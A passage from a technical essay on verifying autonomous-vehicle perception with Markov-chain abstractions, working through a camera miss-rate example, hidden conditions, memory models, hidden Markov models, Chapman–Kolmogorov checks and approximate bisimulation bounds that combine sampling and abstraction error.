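At q = 0.1 this is 0.0125, and at q = 0.5 it is 0.0625. A fleet's risk could therefore rise fivefold from summer to winter with no change to the car, the camera or the software. Relearning the pooled chain from the new frames doesn't solve the problem.

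| Dark drives | True crash probability | Chain relearned from pooled frames | True ÷ chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00125 | 0.0000033 | 380 |
| 10% | 0.0125 | 0.00021 | 61 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.017 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

Pooling causes the largest relative error when the dangerous condition is rare in the data, as it is when teams collect most of their data in good conditions, which they often do.

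It is therefore better to publish the risk for each condition separately and let the operator supply the mix of conditions. If 100 of 1,000 drives were dark, the 95% interval for q (counting drives, not frames) is about 0.082 to 0.120, which gives an overall risk of about 0.010 to 0.015. An operator who doesn't know the mix can use the risk for the worst condition, 0.125, or drive only in bright light.

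The two-part formula assumes the light stays the same while the obstacle is in view. If a car enters a tunnel after the first of the three frames, the crash probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which doesn't match the crash probability for either lighting condition. Watson and colleagues' sequences cover such a change if the engineer includes a scenario boundary at that point.

### Checking a guarantee in a new environment

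*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of whether an existing guarantee applies in a new environment. The method first learns an interval MDP from data in the original environment, using Clopper–Pearson intervals for the estimation errors in each region, or tile, of the state space. A model checker then gives a lower bound on the probability of safe behavior, with confidence 1 − α.

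For the new environment, the method works tile by tile.

1. Start by treating every possible set of error rates as equally plausible.
2. Update this belief with the errors counted in the new data.
3. Draw many sets of error rates from the updated belief, and calculate the share that falls inside the original intervals.

A share of 0.8 means that, given the uniform starting belief, the tile's new error rates lie inside the old intervals with probability 0.8. Peper and colleagues take the median share over all tiles as the confidence that the old model still applies, which doesn't change the safety bound.

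The test used a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. From ten starting positions, the verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. On four new datasets from the original environment, the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large bias added to the position estimates, the median was 0.0000.

Those cases were easy, however, because the agent succeeded every time in the original environment and at most 50.5% of the time in the biased ones. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller biases because they couldn't determine whether those environments were outside the model. They also tested a simulated car that estimates its position from noisy images and has to reach the top of a hill. The bound was 0.9991, but it applied to starting positions fairly close to the goal, with the car already moving fast toward it.

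The median is useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't give the confidence that their theorem requires, because the theorem needs the whole new system to lie inside the interval MDP. If each of the 576 tiles in the waypoint test had a 0.99 probability of being inside, and the tiles were independent, the probability that all of them were inside would be only about 0.003. The median can also stay high when almost half of the tiles have low probabilities, and those could include the tiles where a crash begins.

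The original intervals have a similar problem. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates at one tile but not among the tiles. With α = 0.05 at each of 576 tiles, the union bound gives no guarantee for the model as a whole. The algorithm also doesn't widen the intervals to account for differences inside a tile, which Cleaveland and colleagues did in the braking study.

The main limitation for lasting conditions is that the model draws a new environment state at every step. In the camera example, the check would detect an increase in dark drives from 10% to 50%, because the miss rate would rise from 0.059 to 0.255. But a new city with 10% dark drives would have the same miss rate as the old one, so the check could show a good match even though the crash bound would be more than 50 times too low in both cities.

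### Choosing the scenarios

A condition needs its own scenario if it lasts for many frames and changes the error rates. Random sensor noise that changes with every image can stay in the pooled table, and so can a lasting condition that doesn't affect errors. Light, rain, fog, a dirty lens, the camera model and the airport are plausible candidates for TaxiNet. For each one, the engineer should compare complete rows of the error tables, because overall accuracy can stay the same when the direction of the errors changes.

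Every extra condition divides the data further. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 scenarios, and with 15 positions in each, the 11,108 TaxiNet images would average 23 per row. Even if all 23 were classified correctly, the 95% interval for the error rate would reach almost 15%. The engineer can collect more images, or merge scenarios with similar tables and widen the intervals to cover the remaining differences. If the engineer chose the split by looking for the largest difference in the data, the final intervals should come from a fresh dataset.

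The operator must also be able to recognize the condition. A person can label old images as bright or dark, which is enough to calculate the risk in each condition, but following a rule such as "taxi only in bright light" also requires a light sensor or some other reliable test during operation. In a second case study, Watson and colleagues analyze a model race car, treating straight, left and right segments of track as the conditions, and assume that the car's controller always knows which segment it is on. That assumption would be much stronger if the condition were weather or a damaged camera.

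### When nobody labeled the decisive condition

Splitting by light can make a model look more precise than it is if another lasting condition remains hidden. Suppose that one bright drive in 100 has a dirty lens, with a miss rate of 0.5, and that the other 99 have a miss rate of about 0.005. The average miss rate in bright light is still 0.01, so the bright error table is exactly the same as before. The calculated crash probability is still 0.000001. The true one is about

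0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125,

which is 1,250 times higher.

Comparing whole drives within each scenario may still reveal the problem. Among a thousand bright drives of 100 frames, about ten would have around 50 misses each instead of the expected one. Someone could then look at the images, find the dirt and add a label. If the logs contain only shuffled frames, or no bright drive had a dirty lens, this check won't reveal the problem.

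Pasareanu describes an alternative whose safety guarantee requires neither labels nor error rates. The analysis allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the plane safe. For example, if the plane is well to the right and turned to the right, the network only needs to detect one of these deviations, as long as it doesn't classify the other as its opposite. During operation, a monitor checks the estimates and switches to a safe fallback when they leave the permitted sequences.

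This works without knowing the true position because the model starts from a known position and moves the plane in a fixed way after each action. The sequence of estimates determines the actions and therefore the plane's path. The guarantee covers darkness, a dirty lens and conditions nobody anticipated, but only if the motion model is right. A gust of wind or a slippery taxiway could invalidate the guarantee. The monitor may also stop the plane often, and predicting how often still requires the network's error rates.

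## Adding memory or modelling the hidden variable

Even when nobody recorded the light or the state of the lens, the logs contain some information about them, because a missed obstacle is more likely after another miss. An engineer can use this information by making the last few observations part of the state, or by including the unrecorded variable in the model and inferring its value from the observations.

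### The last few observations as the state

The original camera chain used the pooled miss rate of 0.059 regardless of how many misses came before. When the miss rate is allowed to depend on the previous frame, its estimate from the logs is 0.059 for the first frame and 0.425 after a miss. The estimated crash probability then rises from 0.0002 to 0.059 × 0.425² ≈ 0.0107. When the miss rate can depend on the previous two frames, it is 0.498 after two misses, and the estimated crash probability becomes 0.0125, which is the true value.

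Two frames are enough here only because the obstacle is in view for three. For longer runs of misses, the estimate stays too low.

| Previous frames in the state | Three misses in a row | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.0000000000005 |
| One | 0.0107 | 0.000027 |
| Two | 0.0125 | 0.000095 |
| True probability | 0.0125 | 0.000098 |

A longer run of misses is stronger evidence of darkness, but the model ignores all but the last one or two frames. It makes a similar error after detections. The average miss rate after two successful detections is 0.024, but it is 0.30 if the camera missed the frame just before them. On a long drive, no fixed number of previous frames gives exact predictions.

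Banse and colleagues, who used a point rotating on a circle to show how merging destroys the Markov property, developed the general construction for adding memory. Each state is the sequence of the last ℓ regions the system visited, so ℓ = 1 gives an ordinary Markov chain. At each step, the model drops the oldest region and adds the new one. With n regions, there are n^ℓ states and up to n^(ℓ+1) transitions with non-zero probability. For 25 regions and ℓ = 3, that is 15,625 states and up to 390,625 transition probabilities.

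Adding memory reduces abstraction error but increases estimation error, because the miss probability after each history must be estimated from its own data. Among 1,000 three-frame drives, only about 25 start with two misses. If 12 of those end in a third miss, the 95% interval for the probability of a miss after two misses runs from 0.28 to 0.69.

### An error bound and its assumptions

Banse and colleagues also bound the abstraction error of a memory model using the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance at step k is 0.02, the model's probability that the system is in an unsafe region at that step is wrong by at most 0.02.

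Their bound is the smaller of two quantities. With j = k − ℓ + 1, these are

D₀ + ½ · (m·ρ·δ + r) · (1 − ρ^j) / (1 − ρ) · V and ρ^j · V.

D₀ is the distance at the start. V is 1 if the system starts in its long-run distribution and larger otherwise. The number ρ describes how slowly the influence of the starting point fades, with values near 1 meaning very slowly. The proof treats the m slowest-fading patterns individually. δ is the largest error from approximating one of them by a function that is constant on each sequence of regions, and r limits how much of any other pattern survives a step. (The printed corollary omits the factor ½, which makes it looser but still valid.)

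The first quantity grows with k as approximation errors accumulate, while the second shrinks because the model and the real system approach the same long-run distribution.

This argument requires the system to have exactly one long-run distribution and to converge to it. The engineer also needs output sequences long enough for the system to nearly settle. The camera doesn't meet the first condition, because the light never changes during a drive and bright and dark drives have different long-run miss rates. A single drive, however long, would reveal only one of those rates. The proof also requires the slowest-fading patterns to decay without rotating, which rules out the point on the circle.

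In the numerical examples, a point moves in two dimensions under a linear rule with random noise. Banse and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from one sequence of 100,000 outputs and measured the real total-variation distance over 100 steps. With 25 regions, increasing ℓ from 1 to 2 and then 3 reduced the distance at most steps. A model with 81 regions and ℓ = 2 was also more accurate than one with 729 regions and no extra memory, although both have 531,441 transition probabilities.

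These examples show that memory can help, but the bound was of little use. Banse and colleagues acknowledge that it often exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. In their example, ρ is 0.995 and V is about 2.6, so the second quantity falls below 1 only after about 190 steps. The bound also assumes that the transition probabilities are exact, but the larger models have several times more probabilities to estimate than there are transitions in the data. Finally, the bound covers only one time step at a time, so to bound the chance of a crash at any point within a horizon, the engineer would have to add up the model's crash probability and the error bound for every step.

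### Why memory works better without randomness

In a deterministic system, each point has only one possible next region, so an engineer can divide region A₁ into the points that go to A₁ next and those that go to A₂. Repeating this division, which Banse and colleagues call the domino rule, produces smaller regions, so remembering more outputs amounts to using a finer grid. With random noise, the same point may go to either region, so no such division exists.

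Guarantees for deterministic systems are stronger. In 2022, Banse and colleagues returned to the system in which every run that crosses from a to b goes straight back to a. A model with ℓ = 2 produces exactly the same sequences as the real system. They also proved a convergence theorem for deterministic systems in which two points that produce the same outputs forever must approach each other. As ℓ grows, the model's behavior matches that of the real system with a disturbance that shrinks to zero. This proof also assumes exact probabilities.

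In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2024) add memory selectively. Their algorithm tries extending each state by one output, measures how much each extension changes the probabilities of output sequences, and keeps the extension with the largest effect. For deterministic systems with an invertible rule of motion, they prove that the model includes every output sequence that the real system produces with positive probability. The model could still give those sequences the wrong probabilities, for example by underestimating the probability of a crash by a factor of a thousand.

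### Putting the light into the model

A hidden Markov model has hidden states that follow a Markov chain, and each hidden state has its own probability for each observation. For the camera, the hidden states are "bright" and "dark", and the observations are "miss" and "detection". The model needs only the share of dark drives and the two miss rates, and it gives exact predictions for runs of any length. If the light can change during a drive, the engineer adds the per-frame probability of each change.

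The observer's knowledge of the hidden state is a belief, a probability for each hidden state given the observations so far. If b is the probability that the drive is dark, Bayes' rule changes it after a miss to

b′ = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.01(1 − b)).

A miss on the first frame raises the probability of the hidden state in which misses are more likely from 0.1 to 0.85, while a detection would lower it to 0.05. After one miss, the hidden Markov model puts the probability of two more at 0.21, while the pooled chain puts it at 0.0035. A monitor that brakes when the risk exceeds 0.1 would therefore brake after the first miss if it used the hidden Markov model, but would still not brake after the second if it used the pooled chain.

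A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds actions, which a controller chooses without seeing the hidden state. The belief summarizes everything in the history that helps predict the future, so a process that uses the belief as its state is Markovian. But beliefs vary continuously, and there may be infinitely many of them. For the camera, the belief depends only on the numbers of misses and detections, so a drive of 100 frames can produce at most 5,151 different beliefs, even though there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences of misses and detections. If the light can change, the order matters too, and the number of beliefs can grow much faster.

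### What the observations reveal about hidden states

If nobody labeled the light, the engineer has to infer the share of dark drives and the two miss rates from the pattern of misses. Suppose the logs contain only pairs of frames, which show that the camera misses one frame with probability 0.059 and two in a row with probability 0.0251. Two very different explanations fit these figures exactly:

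- About 14% of drives have a miss rate of 0.425, and the camera never misses on the rest.
- On about 2.4% of drives the camera misses every frame, and on the rest it has a miss rate of 0.036.

The first explanation gives a crash probability of 0.0107 and the second gives 0.0239. If misses are independent given the condition, these are the lowest and highest values for any mixture of lasting conditions that fits the pairs. The model with one previous frame also gives 0.0107, the most optimistic estimate in this range.

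Triples of frames determine all three numbers if there are exactly two conditions, but the engineer rarely knows how many conditions there are. Suppose one drive in 10,000 has a completely broken camera. The probability of three misses in a row rises only from 0.0125 to 0.0126, while the probability of ten in a row doubles. A model with two hidden states could therefore fit the short runs almost perfectly and still give only half the true probability of ten misses in a row.

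### Learned models for runtime monitors

Skurka and colleagues avoid this inference problem by training their interval hidden Markov models on simulated runs in which the true states are known, so the states are hidden only from the monitor during operation. Given a sequence of sensor readings, the monitor reports the highest expected risk under any hidden Markov model within the learned intervals. They prove that this reported risk is never lower than the risk computed from the true model, if the true model lies within the intervals.

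Learning starts with intervals that run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If a state occurs N times in the new data and a certain transition follows k times, the algorithm replaces each end of that transition's interval by

(n × old end + k) / (n + N),

where n is a chosen weight for the old interval. It uses a smaller n when the new frequencies contradict the old interval. The algorithm then tests the monitor on sampled sensor readings and collects more runs where the range of possible risks is widest. The intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data.

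That guarantee holds only if the list of states is correct, the possible transitions are known and complete simulated runs are available. It also gives no confidence level for finite data. The intervals shrink as 1/N, but sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. For example, with n = 10 and 10,000 visits to a state whose true transition probability is 0.5, the learned interval is about 0.001 wide, compared with 0.02 for a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The learned interval would contain the true value in fewer than one in ten repetitions. An engineer who needs a PAC guarantee therefore needs a different interval.

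The learned monitors nonetheless overestimated the risk in nearly all tests, while ordinary hidden Markov models underestimated it for almost half of the sequences in a typical benchmark. Skurka and colleagues also trained monitors without some of the system's variables, so the convergence guarantee no longer applied. Most of these monitors still overestimated the risk. In a model of snakes and ladders, however, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk and missed more unsafe runs than an ideal monitor would at the same alarm threshold. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method's risk estimates were far from ideal, and a larger airport model didn't finish within 12 hours.

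### Learning states from whole histories

In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) look for a Markov abstraction without requiring a list of hidden states. By their definition, a Markov abstraction assigns each history to one of finitely many states. Two histories may share a state only if they give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward under every action. A process is a regular decision process if a finite-state machine can compute these probabilities from the history.

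Such a machine can retain information from the distant past. In one of their test problems, the best of several slot machines pays nothing on the turn after every k-th pull. A player who sees only the last few turns may not know how many pulls came before, but a counter with only a few states solves the problem.

The algorithm builds the machine step by step by comparing what follows different histories. It merges histories that appear equivalent and creates a new state for those that differ. R-MAX, the learning algorithm that Starre and colleagues analyzed for merged states, explores the part of the machine found so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method finds a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

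This result assumes that a finite Markov abstraction exists. Ronca and colleagues prove that one exists for any POMDP with finitely many reachable beliefs. The camera meets this condition with at most three frames per obstacle, and the beliefs after zero, one and two misses correspond to the states of the original chain. It does not meet the condition for drives of unlimited length, because the number of beliefs is infinite.

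Even when a finite abstraction exists, learning it can take a lot of data. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent couldn't see its position in 20% of steps, the method reached optimal behavior after about 500,000 episodes. On some problems it didn't converge, and it did poorly when different states had similar observation probabilities. That is a serious limitation for safety, where the important differences are often small in absolute terms. Reliably distinguishing a failure probability of 0.001 from one of 0.002 takes tens of thousands of visits to each state. Like Starre and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee concerns reward, not the probability of failure.

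### Hidden states with uncertain probabilities

Estimating a hidden-state model from data leaves its probabilities uncertain. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cover worst-case evaluation for visible states with general sets of plausible transition probabilities, such as intervals, and list POMDPs among the related models. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) considers changes in the observation probabilities, such as a change in a camera's miss rate in the dark. It cites a 2025 method by Galesloot and colleagues that uses recurrent neural networks to plan pessimistically in POMDPs with uncertain probabilities.

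In the camera example, combining the earlier 95% intervals for the share of dark drives and the miss rate in the dark puts the crash probability between about 0.008 and 0.018, with at least 90% confidence. The interval model without the share of dark drives gave an upper bound of 0.150, about eight times higher. The tighter bound is valid only if the set of plausible probabilities contains the true ones and the model includes every relevant hidden state.

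### A two-step check

A simple test can show that a model needs one of these repairs. The engineer squares the matrix of one-step transition probabilities to get the model's two-step predictions, then compares these with the two-step frequencies in the logs. For the camera, the pooled model predicts two misses in a row with probability 0.059² ≈ 0.0035, but the frequency in the logs is 0.0251. At that frequency, about 25 in 1,000 drives begin with two misses, while the model predicts three or four. As with other counts, the comparison should treat each drive as one unit.

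The test relies on the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, which every Markov process satisfies:

P(s″ two steps after s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · P(s″ | s′), summing over all s′.

Researchers who simulate molecules use the same test over longer intervals. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) says they usually apply it to the probability of staying in a long-lived state. This requires data with many entries into that state and exits from it. *Markov properties in presence of measurement noise* (2007) calls the equation a very robust criterion in practice, although satisfying it doesn't establish the Markov property.

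A clear violation rules out the Markov property, but a pass doesn't prove it. *Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2020) points out that the property must hold for all conditional probabilities, including those that depend on a longer past. Consider a different invented camera that also misses 5.9% of frames:

| Misses in three frames | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8300 |
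| Exactly one, equally likely in any frame | 0.1666 |
| Exactly two | 0 |
| Three | 0.0035 |

The camera misses both of any two frames with probability 0.059² = 0.0035, so any two frames are independent and the two-step check finds no error. But two misses always lead to a third, so the crash probability is also 0.0035, 17 times the chain's prediction of 0.0002. Checking runs of three frames would expose the error, but a similar example could pass that check and fail at four.

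Joseph Doob once told William Feller that a process can satisfy the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation without being Markov. Feller didn't believe it at first, but then constructed an example. He regarded such processes as pathological. Canturk and Breuer (2024), in *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes*, disagree and show how to create them by modifying ordinary Markov processes. They may even be typical in a mathematical sense. *Chapman-Kolmogorov Equation for Non-Markovian Shift-Invariant Measures* proves that processes with infinite memory are dense among all stationary processes that satisfy the equation for a given transition matrix. Some process with infinite memory therefore lies arbitrarily close to any process in the class, including the Markov chain itself.

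The check also becomes less sensitive as the model improves. The camera model with one previous frame predicts pairs of misses correctly, so the engineer has to test it on triples. It predicts about 11 triple misses in 1,000 drives, while the true average is 12.5, and random variation would easily hide that difference.

Formal statistical tests can examine longer histories. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops one for logged decisions. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applies such a test to the paths of human-driven and automated vehicles. The test can also check whether a given number of past states is enough. These tests start from the hypothesis that the Markov property holds, so failing to reject it may only mean that there were too few data. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) adds that, when a process can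 change over time, the number of dependencies to test grows as measurements become more frequent. It proposes a shortcut and develops the theory for Gaussian processes.

Morvai and Weiss (2005), in *Order Estimation of Markov Chains*, estimate how much memory a process needs by finding the shortest history for which adding earlier observations barely changes the frequencies of the next one. If a finite history is enough, the estimate eventually settles on the right length; otherwise, it grows without limit. The source must be stationary and one long sequence must be representative of it, so a single drive in constant light would not be enough.

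The engineer can't tell from the method when the estimate has settled. Morvai and Weiss also cite Bailey's result that no yes-or-no test can reliably decide, even in the long run, whether a process is a mixing Markov chain, one whose distant past and future are nearly independent. At any finite sample size, their estimator ignores rare histories. With a million observations and one permitted choice of settings, it uses only histories that occur more than 1,000 times in the second half of the data, and it ignores differences below about 0.06. It would therefore miss a sequence of events that occurs 500 times in that half, even if a crash followed every time.

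## Bounding the error that remains: approximate bisimulation and confidence bounds together

Better states, longer memory and explicit hidden variables reduce abstraction error, but no test on the logs can prove that none is left. If an engineer knows how much the merged states can differ in a single step, approximate bisimulation can still bound the effect on the final result over a whole run. The same formula can include sampling error.

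### From one step to many

Exact bisimulation requires merged states to have equal probabilities of moving to each group. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, study a version with a tolerance ε. It starts from a relation R, which lists the pairs of states that count as similar. For any set of states T, let R(T) be the set of all states similar to at least one member of T. R is an ε-bisimulation if similar states s₁ and s₂ always have the same label and, for every T,

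P(s₂, R(T)) ≥ P(s₁, T) − ε,

with the same condition when s₁ and s₂ swap places. Whatever s₁ does next, s₂ does something similar almost as often, with a shortfall of at most ε.

Bian and Abate prove that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any event over the next k steps differs between them by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The event can be anything that depends only on the labels, such as "a crash within k steps" or "two warnings in a row and then a crash".

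Their proof is by induction, but a coupling shows more directly why the bound holds. A coupling runs two chains side by side and links their random choices without changing either chain's own probabilities. If the current states are similar, the condition above lets us link the choices so that the next states are also similar with probability at least 1 − ε. The chains therefore stay similar for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. In those runs all the labels agree, so the event happens in both chains or in neither. Only the other runs can make the event's probability differ between the two chains.

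| Tolerance ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

A one-step tolerance ε of 0.01 allows the two probabilities to differ by up to 0.63 over 100 steps. To keep the difference below 0.01, ε has to be about 0.0001. The bound is also absolute, so rare events require a much smaller ε. Showing that a crash probability is below one in a million over 1,000 steps requires an ε of less than about one in a billion.

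No smaller bound holds for every pair of states. If one state is safe forever and the other fails with probability ε at each step, their probabilities of failing within k steps are 0 and 1 − (1 − ε)^k, so the difference equals the bound. But the bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular pair. Bian and Abate describe two states that produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities but are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below 1/2, because one makes its random choice a step earlier than the other.

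Bian and Abate apply the bound to a weather example with known equations, in which the chance of rain depends on the humidity and on whether it rained the day before. They divide humidity into 1,000 ranges, which gives a tolerance of 0.001. Starting from a dry day with humidity 0.5, the finite model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, with an error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound.

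### Similar neighbors do not make a similar group

An earlier definition looks almost the same but doesn't give this bound. In *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen (2012) compare two states' probabilities of moving into a set only when the set is closed, meaning that it contains every state similar to any of its members. Suppose there are 101 states, t₀ to t₁₀₀, and state tᵢ fails at the next step with probability i/100. Neighbors differ by 0.01, so they count as similar, and a closed set that contains one of these states must therefore contain them all. As a result, a state that always moves to t₀ counts as similar to one that always moves to t₁₀₀, even though after two steps the first has failed with probability 0 and the second with probability 1. Bian and Abate use a chain of this kind to show that the closed-set definition cannot give a useful general bound.

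D'Innocenzo and colleagues give their own bound, which depends on the number of groups and can grow very quickly. For the dice game craps with six groups and a tolerance of 0.001, it exceeds 1 at the fifth step. They can tighten it for particular events.

The same problem can arise in clustering. If an algorithm adds a situation to a cluster whenever it resembles one existing member, the cluster can become a long chain in which neighbors are similar but the two ends are very different. Every pair of members in a merged group therefore has to meet the tolerance.

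This requirement makes it hard to find the best merge. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which state s can share a group with t, or t with u, but all three can't share one, so there is no single largest grouping. Deciding whether any valid grouping puts two given states together is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Finding which pairs of states are ε-bisimilar, without forming groups, takes polynomial time, but the standard bound grows as the seventh power of the number of states, which is 10²¹ for 1,000 states.

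### Events without a time limit

As the horizon k grows, the bound 1 − (1 − ε)^k approaches 1 and stops being informative. No better bound can avoid this without further assumptions. Spork and colleagues give three states that are pairwise ε-bisimilar, for ε as small as one likes, but eventually reach a goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. These probabilities arise if, for example, the first state loops forever and the other two each leave with probability ε per step. The second goes to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, and the third always goes to the goal.

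The trouble comes from treating a state that can never reach the goal as similar to one that can. The solution is to give all states that can't reach the goal a label of their own. Similar states must have the same label, so this rules out such pairs. Let N be the number of steps before a run reaches either the goal or one of the newly labeled states. The probabilities of ever reaching the goal then differ by at most

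ε × (expected value of N).

Spork and colleagues credit this result to Haesaert and colleagues and show that some chains attain the bound exactly.

The first warehouse robot in the earlier example docks or collides with probability 0.2 at each step, so its runs last five steps on average. It collides with probability 0.05. If another robot is ε-bisimilar to it with ε = 0.001, that robot's collision probability lies between 0.045 and 0.055, with no time limit. Because similarity works in both directions, the expected number of steps can come from either system, so an engineer can calculate it in the finite model. Assigning the labels is the difficult part, because it requires knowing which states can never lead to a crash, and that can't be determined from logs alone.

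The effect of past states and errors gradually fades if the chain's coefficient of ergodicity, the largest total-variation distance between any two rows of the transition matrix, is below 1. D'Innocenzo and colleagues use this coefficient to bound the long-run error. But the coefficient equals 1 in any chain with two states that the system can never leave, such as "docked" and "collided". Most safety models have such states, so this result seldom helps bound the probability of an eventual crash.

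### Both errors in one bound

So far, both chains have had known probabilities. For a learned model, let a row be the list of probabilities of moving from one state to each abstract state, and measure the distance between rows in total variation. From here on, ε is the sampling error. The combined bound needs two conditions:

1. Each learned row is within ε of some weighted average of the concrete rows in its abstract state.
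2. The concrete rows within each abstract state are within η of one another.

The first condition follows from the counts, by the martingale argument for merged states. The condition allows any weighted average, so the engineer doesn't have to know the weights.

For any concrete state x inside abstract state s, the second condition puts the row of x within η of every other row in s, and therefore within η of any average of them. The first condition puts the learned row within ε of one such average. The row of x is therefore within ε + η of the learned row.

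The coupling argument then works as before. Start the real system in x and the learned chain in s. At each step, the two can be linked so that they move to the same abstract state with probability at least 1 − ε − η. The probability of any event over k steps therefore differs between model and system by at most

1 − (1 − ε − η)^k.

The bound holds with the same confidence as the first condition, so if all the learned rows are within ε of their averages with 95% confidence, the bound has 95% confidence too. The abstract states don't need to be Markovian, because η covers anything that could be inferred about x from the past. In an MDP, both conditions must hold for every action, and the policy must use only the abstract states.

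With ε = 0.002, η = 0.003 and k = 50, the bound is 0.22. If the system and the model were equally likely to have produced a run of 50 steps, someone who watched the run would guess its source correctly at most 61% of the time. With unlimited data, ε is 0, but the bound falls only to 0.14.

The next table shows how much data this takes for a chain with 20 abstract states, 50 steps and an overall confidence of 95%. It uses the sharper form of Azuma's inequality.

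| Visits to each state | Sampling error ε | Bound if η = 0 | Bound if η = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 2.5 million | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Increasing the number of visits from 2.5 million to 100 million cuts the bound by a factor of six if the merge is exact, but only by about a third if η is 0.003. Beyond that point, the engineer gains more by splitting states than by collecting more data for the existing ones.

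The formula is more useful for planning than for the final result. In the camera example, the miss rates of bright and dark frames differ by 0.49, so even with unlimited data the bound on the error over three frames is 1 − 0.51³, or 0.87. With the same knowledge, widening the intervals and running a model checker gives a crash probability of at most 0.125. The checker does better because it uses the fact that a crash takes three misses in a row, whereas the formula counts any disagreement between model and system as if it could decide the outcome. If every state could lead straight to a crash, the two methods would give similar results. The formula's advantage is that one calculation covers every event within the horizon.

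An engineer who can calculate the concrete rows can reduce the one-step error by choosing the model's rows well. The usual method copies the row of one representative concrete state. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes*, instead build rows near the middle of each group's range, which at best halves the error. In their example of a chain with 11 states and three groups, the largest one-step error falls from 0.06 to 0.05, which lowers the bound over 20 steps from 0.71 to 0.64. A row learned from counts isn't guaranteed this reduction, because the logged average may lie at one end of the range.

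Zacchia Lun and colleagues measure the error as the largest difference in the probability of moving to any single group. This equals total variation when there are at most three groups, but can be smaller when there are more. With four groups, the rows (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) differ by 0.01 for each group, but by 0.02 for the first two together. If those two groups are the unsafe ones, a bound based on 0.01 is already wrong after one step.

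### Where η can come from

For a continuous system, η can come from a limit on how quickly the transition probabilities change. Bian and Abate assume that the next state has a probability density, and that moving the present state by a distance d changes this density by at most K · d at every point. If V is the volume of the whole state space and no cell is wider than d, then

η ≤ ½ · K · V · d.

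Suppose a robot drives in a 10-meter aisle, and moving its starting point by one meter changes the density of its next position by at most 0.02 per meter. Then η is at most 0.1 times the cell width in meters. An η of 0.003 requires 3-centimeter cells, or 334 cells in total. Reducing the 50-step bound to 0.01 requires cells of about 2 millimeters, even if the transition probabilities are known exactly.

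Structure that allows exact merges, such as interchangeable components, gives an η of 0. If a simulator can start in any concrete state, the engineer can estimate individual rows, but comparing a sample of rows shows only how much those rows differ. The engineer still needs a limit such as K to bound the differences for the states in between.

η can't be estimated from data when nobody observes the concrete state. Suppose the light in the camera example changed at random before every frame, with one frame in ten dark. The logs would have exactly the same distribution as those of a camera that always misses with probability 0.059, so no statistical test on the misses could tell the two cameras apart, however long the logs are. Yet η is 0.49 for the first camera and 0 for the second. The pooled chain is correct for both as long as the light keeps changing this way, but it becomes wrong for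 the first if someone drives the car through a whole night.

An η chosen by expert judgment is therefore an assumption of the guarantee, and the 95% confidence level doesn't cover the chance that η is wrong. Publishing the bound for several values of η at least lets readers see how much the bound depends on that choice. With ε = 0.002 and 50 steps, raising η from 0.003 to 0.01 increases the bound from 0.22 to 0.45.

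### Learning a bisimulation function from data

For continuous systems, exact agreement on the abstract state is often more than the engineer needs. A model that puts a drone 10 centimeters from its true position may be good enough. Lavaei and colleagues measure this kind of closeness with a stochastic bisimulation function S, which gives a number to each pair of a real state x and a model state x̂. It has to meet two conditions:

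- α · ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ S(x, x̂), so S is large whenever the two states are far apart;
- after one step with the same action and the same noise, the expected value of S is at most S(x, x̂) + ψ.

The first condition ties S to distance, and the second limits how fast S grows on average. Together they imply that the system and the model get at least d apart within k steps with probability at most

(S at the start + ψ · k) / (α · d²).

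To learn S, Lavaei and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of chosen formulas, such as the squared difference in each coordinate. They then use an optimization program to search for weights that satisfy both conditions by some margin at many randomly sampled states. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the conditions can change between samples, so if the margin is large enough, the conditions hold everywhere with the stated confidence.

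The method requires the engineer to observe the full state, start the system in chosen states and repeat each step many times with independent noise. It therefore can't help with a hidden variable, which the engineer can neither observe nor set. The Lipschitz constant and a bound on the variance of S must also come from outside the data.

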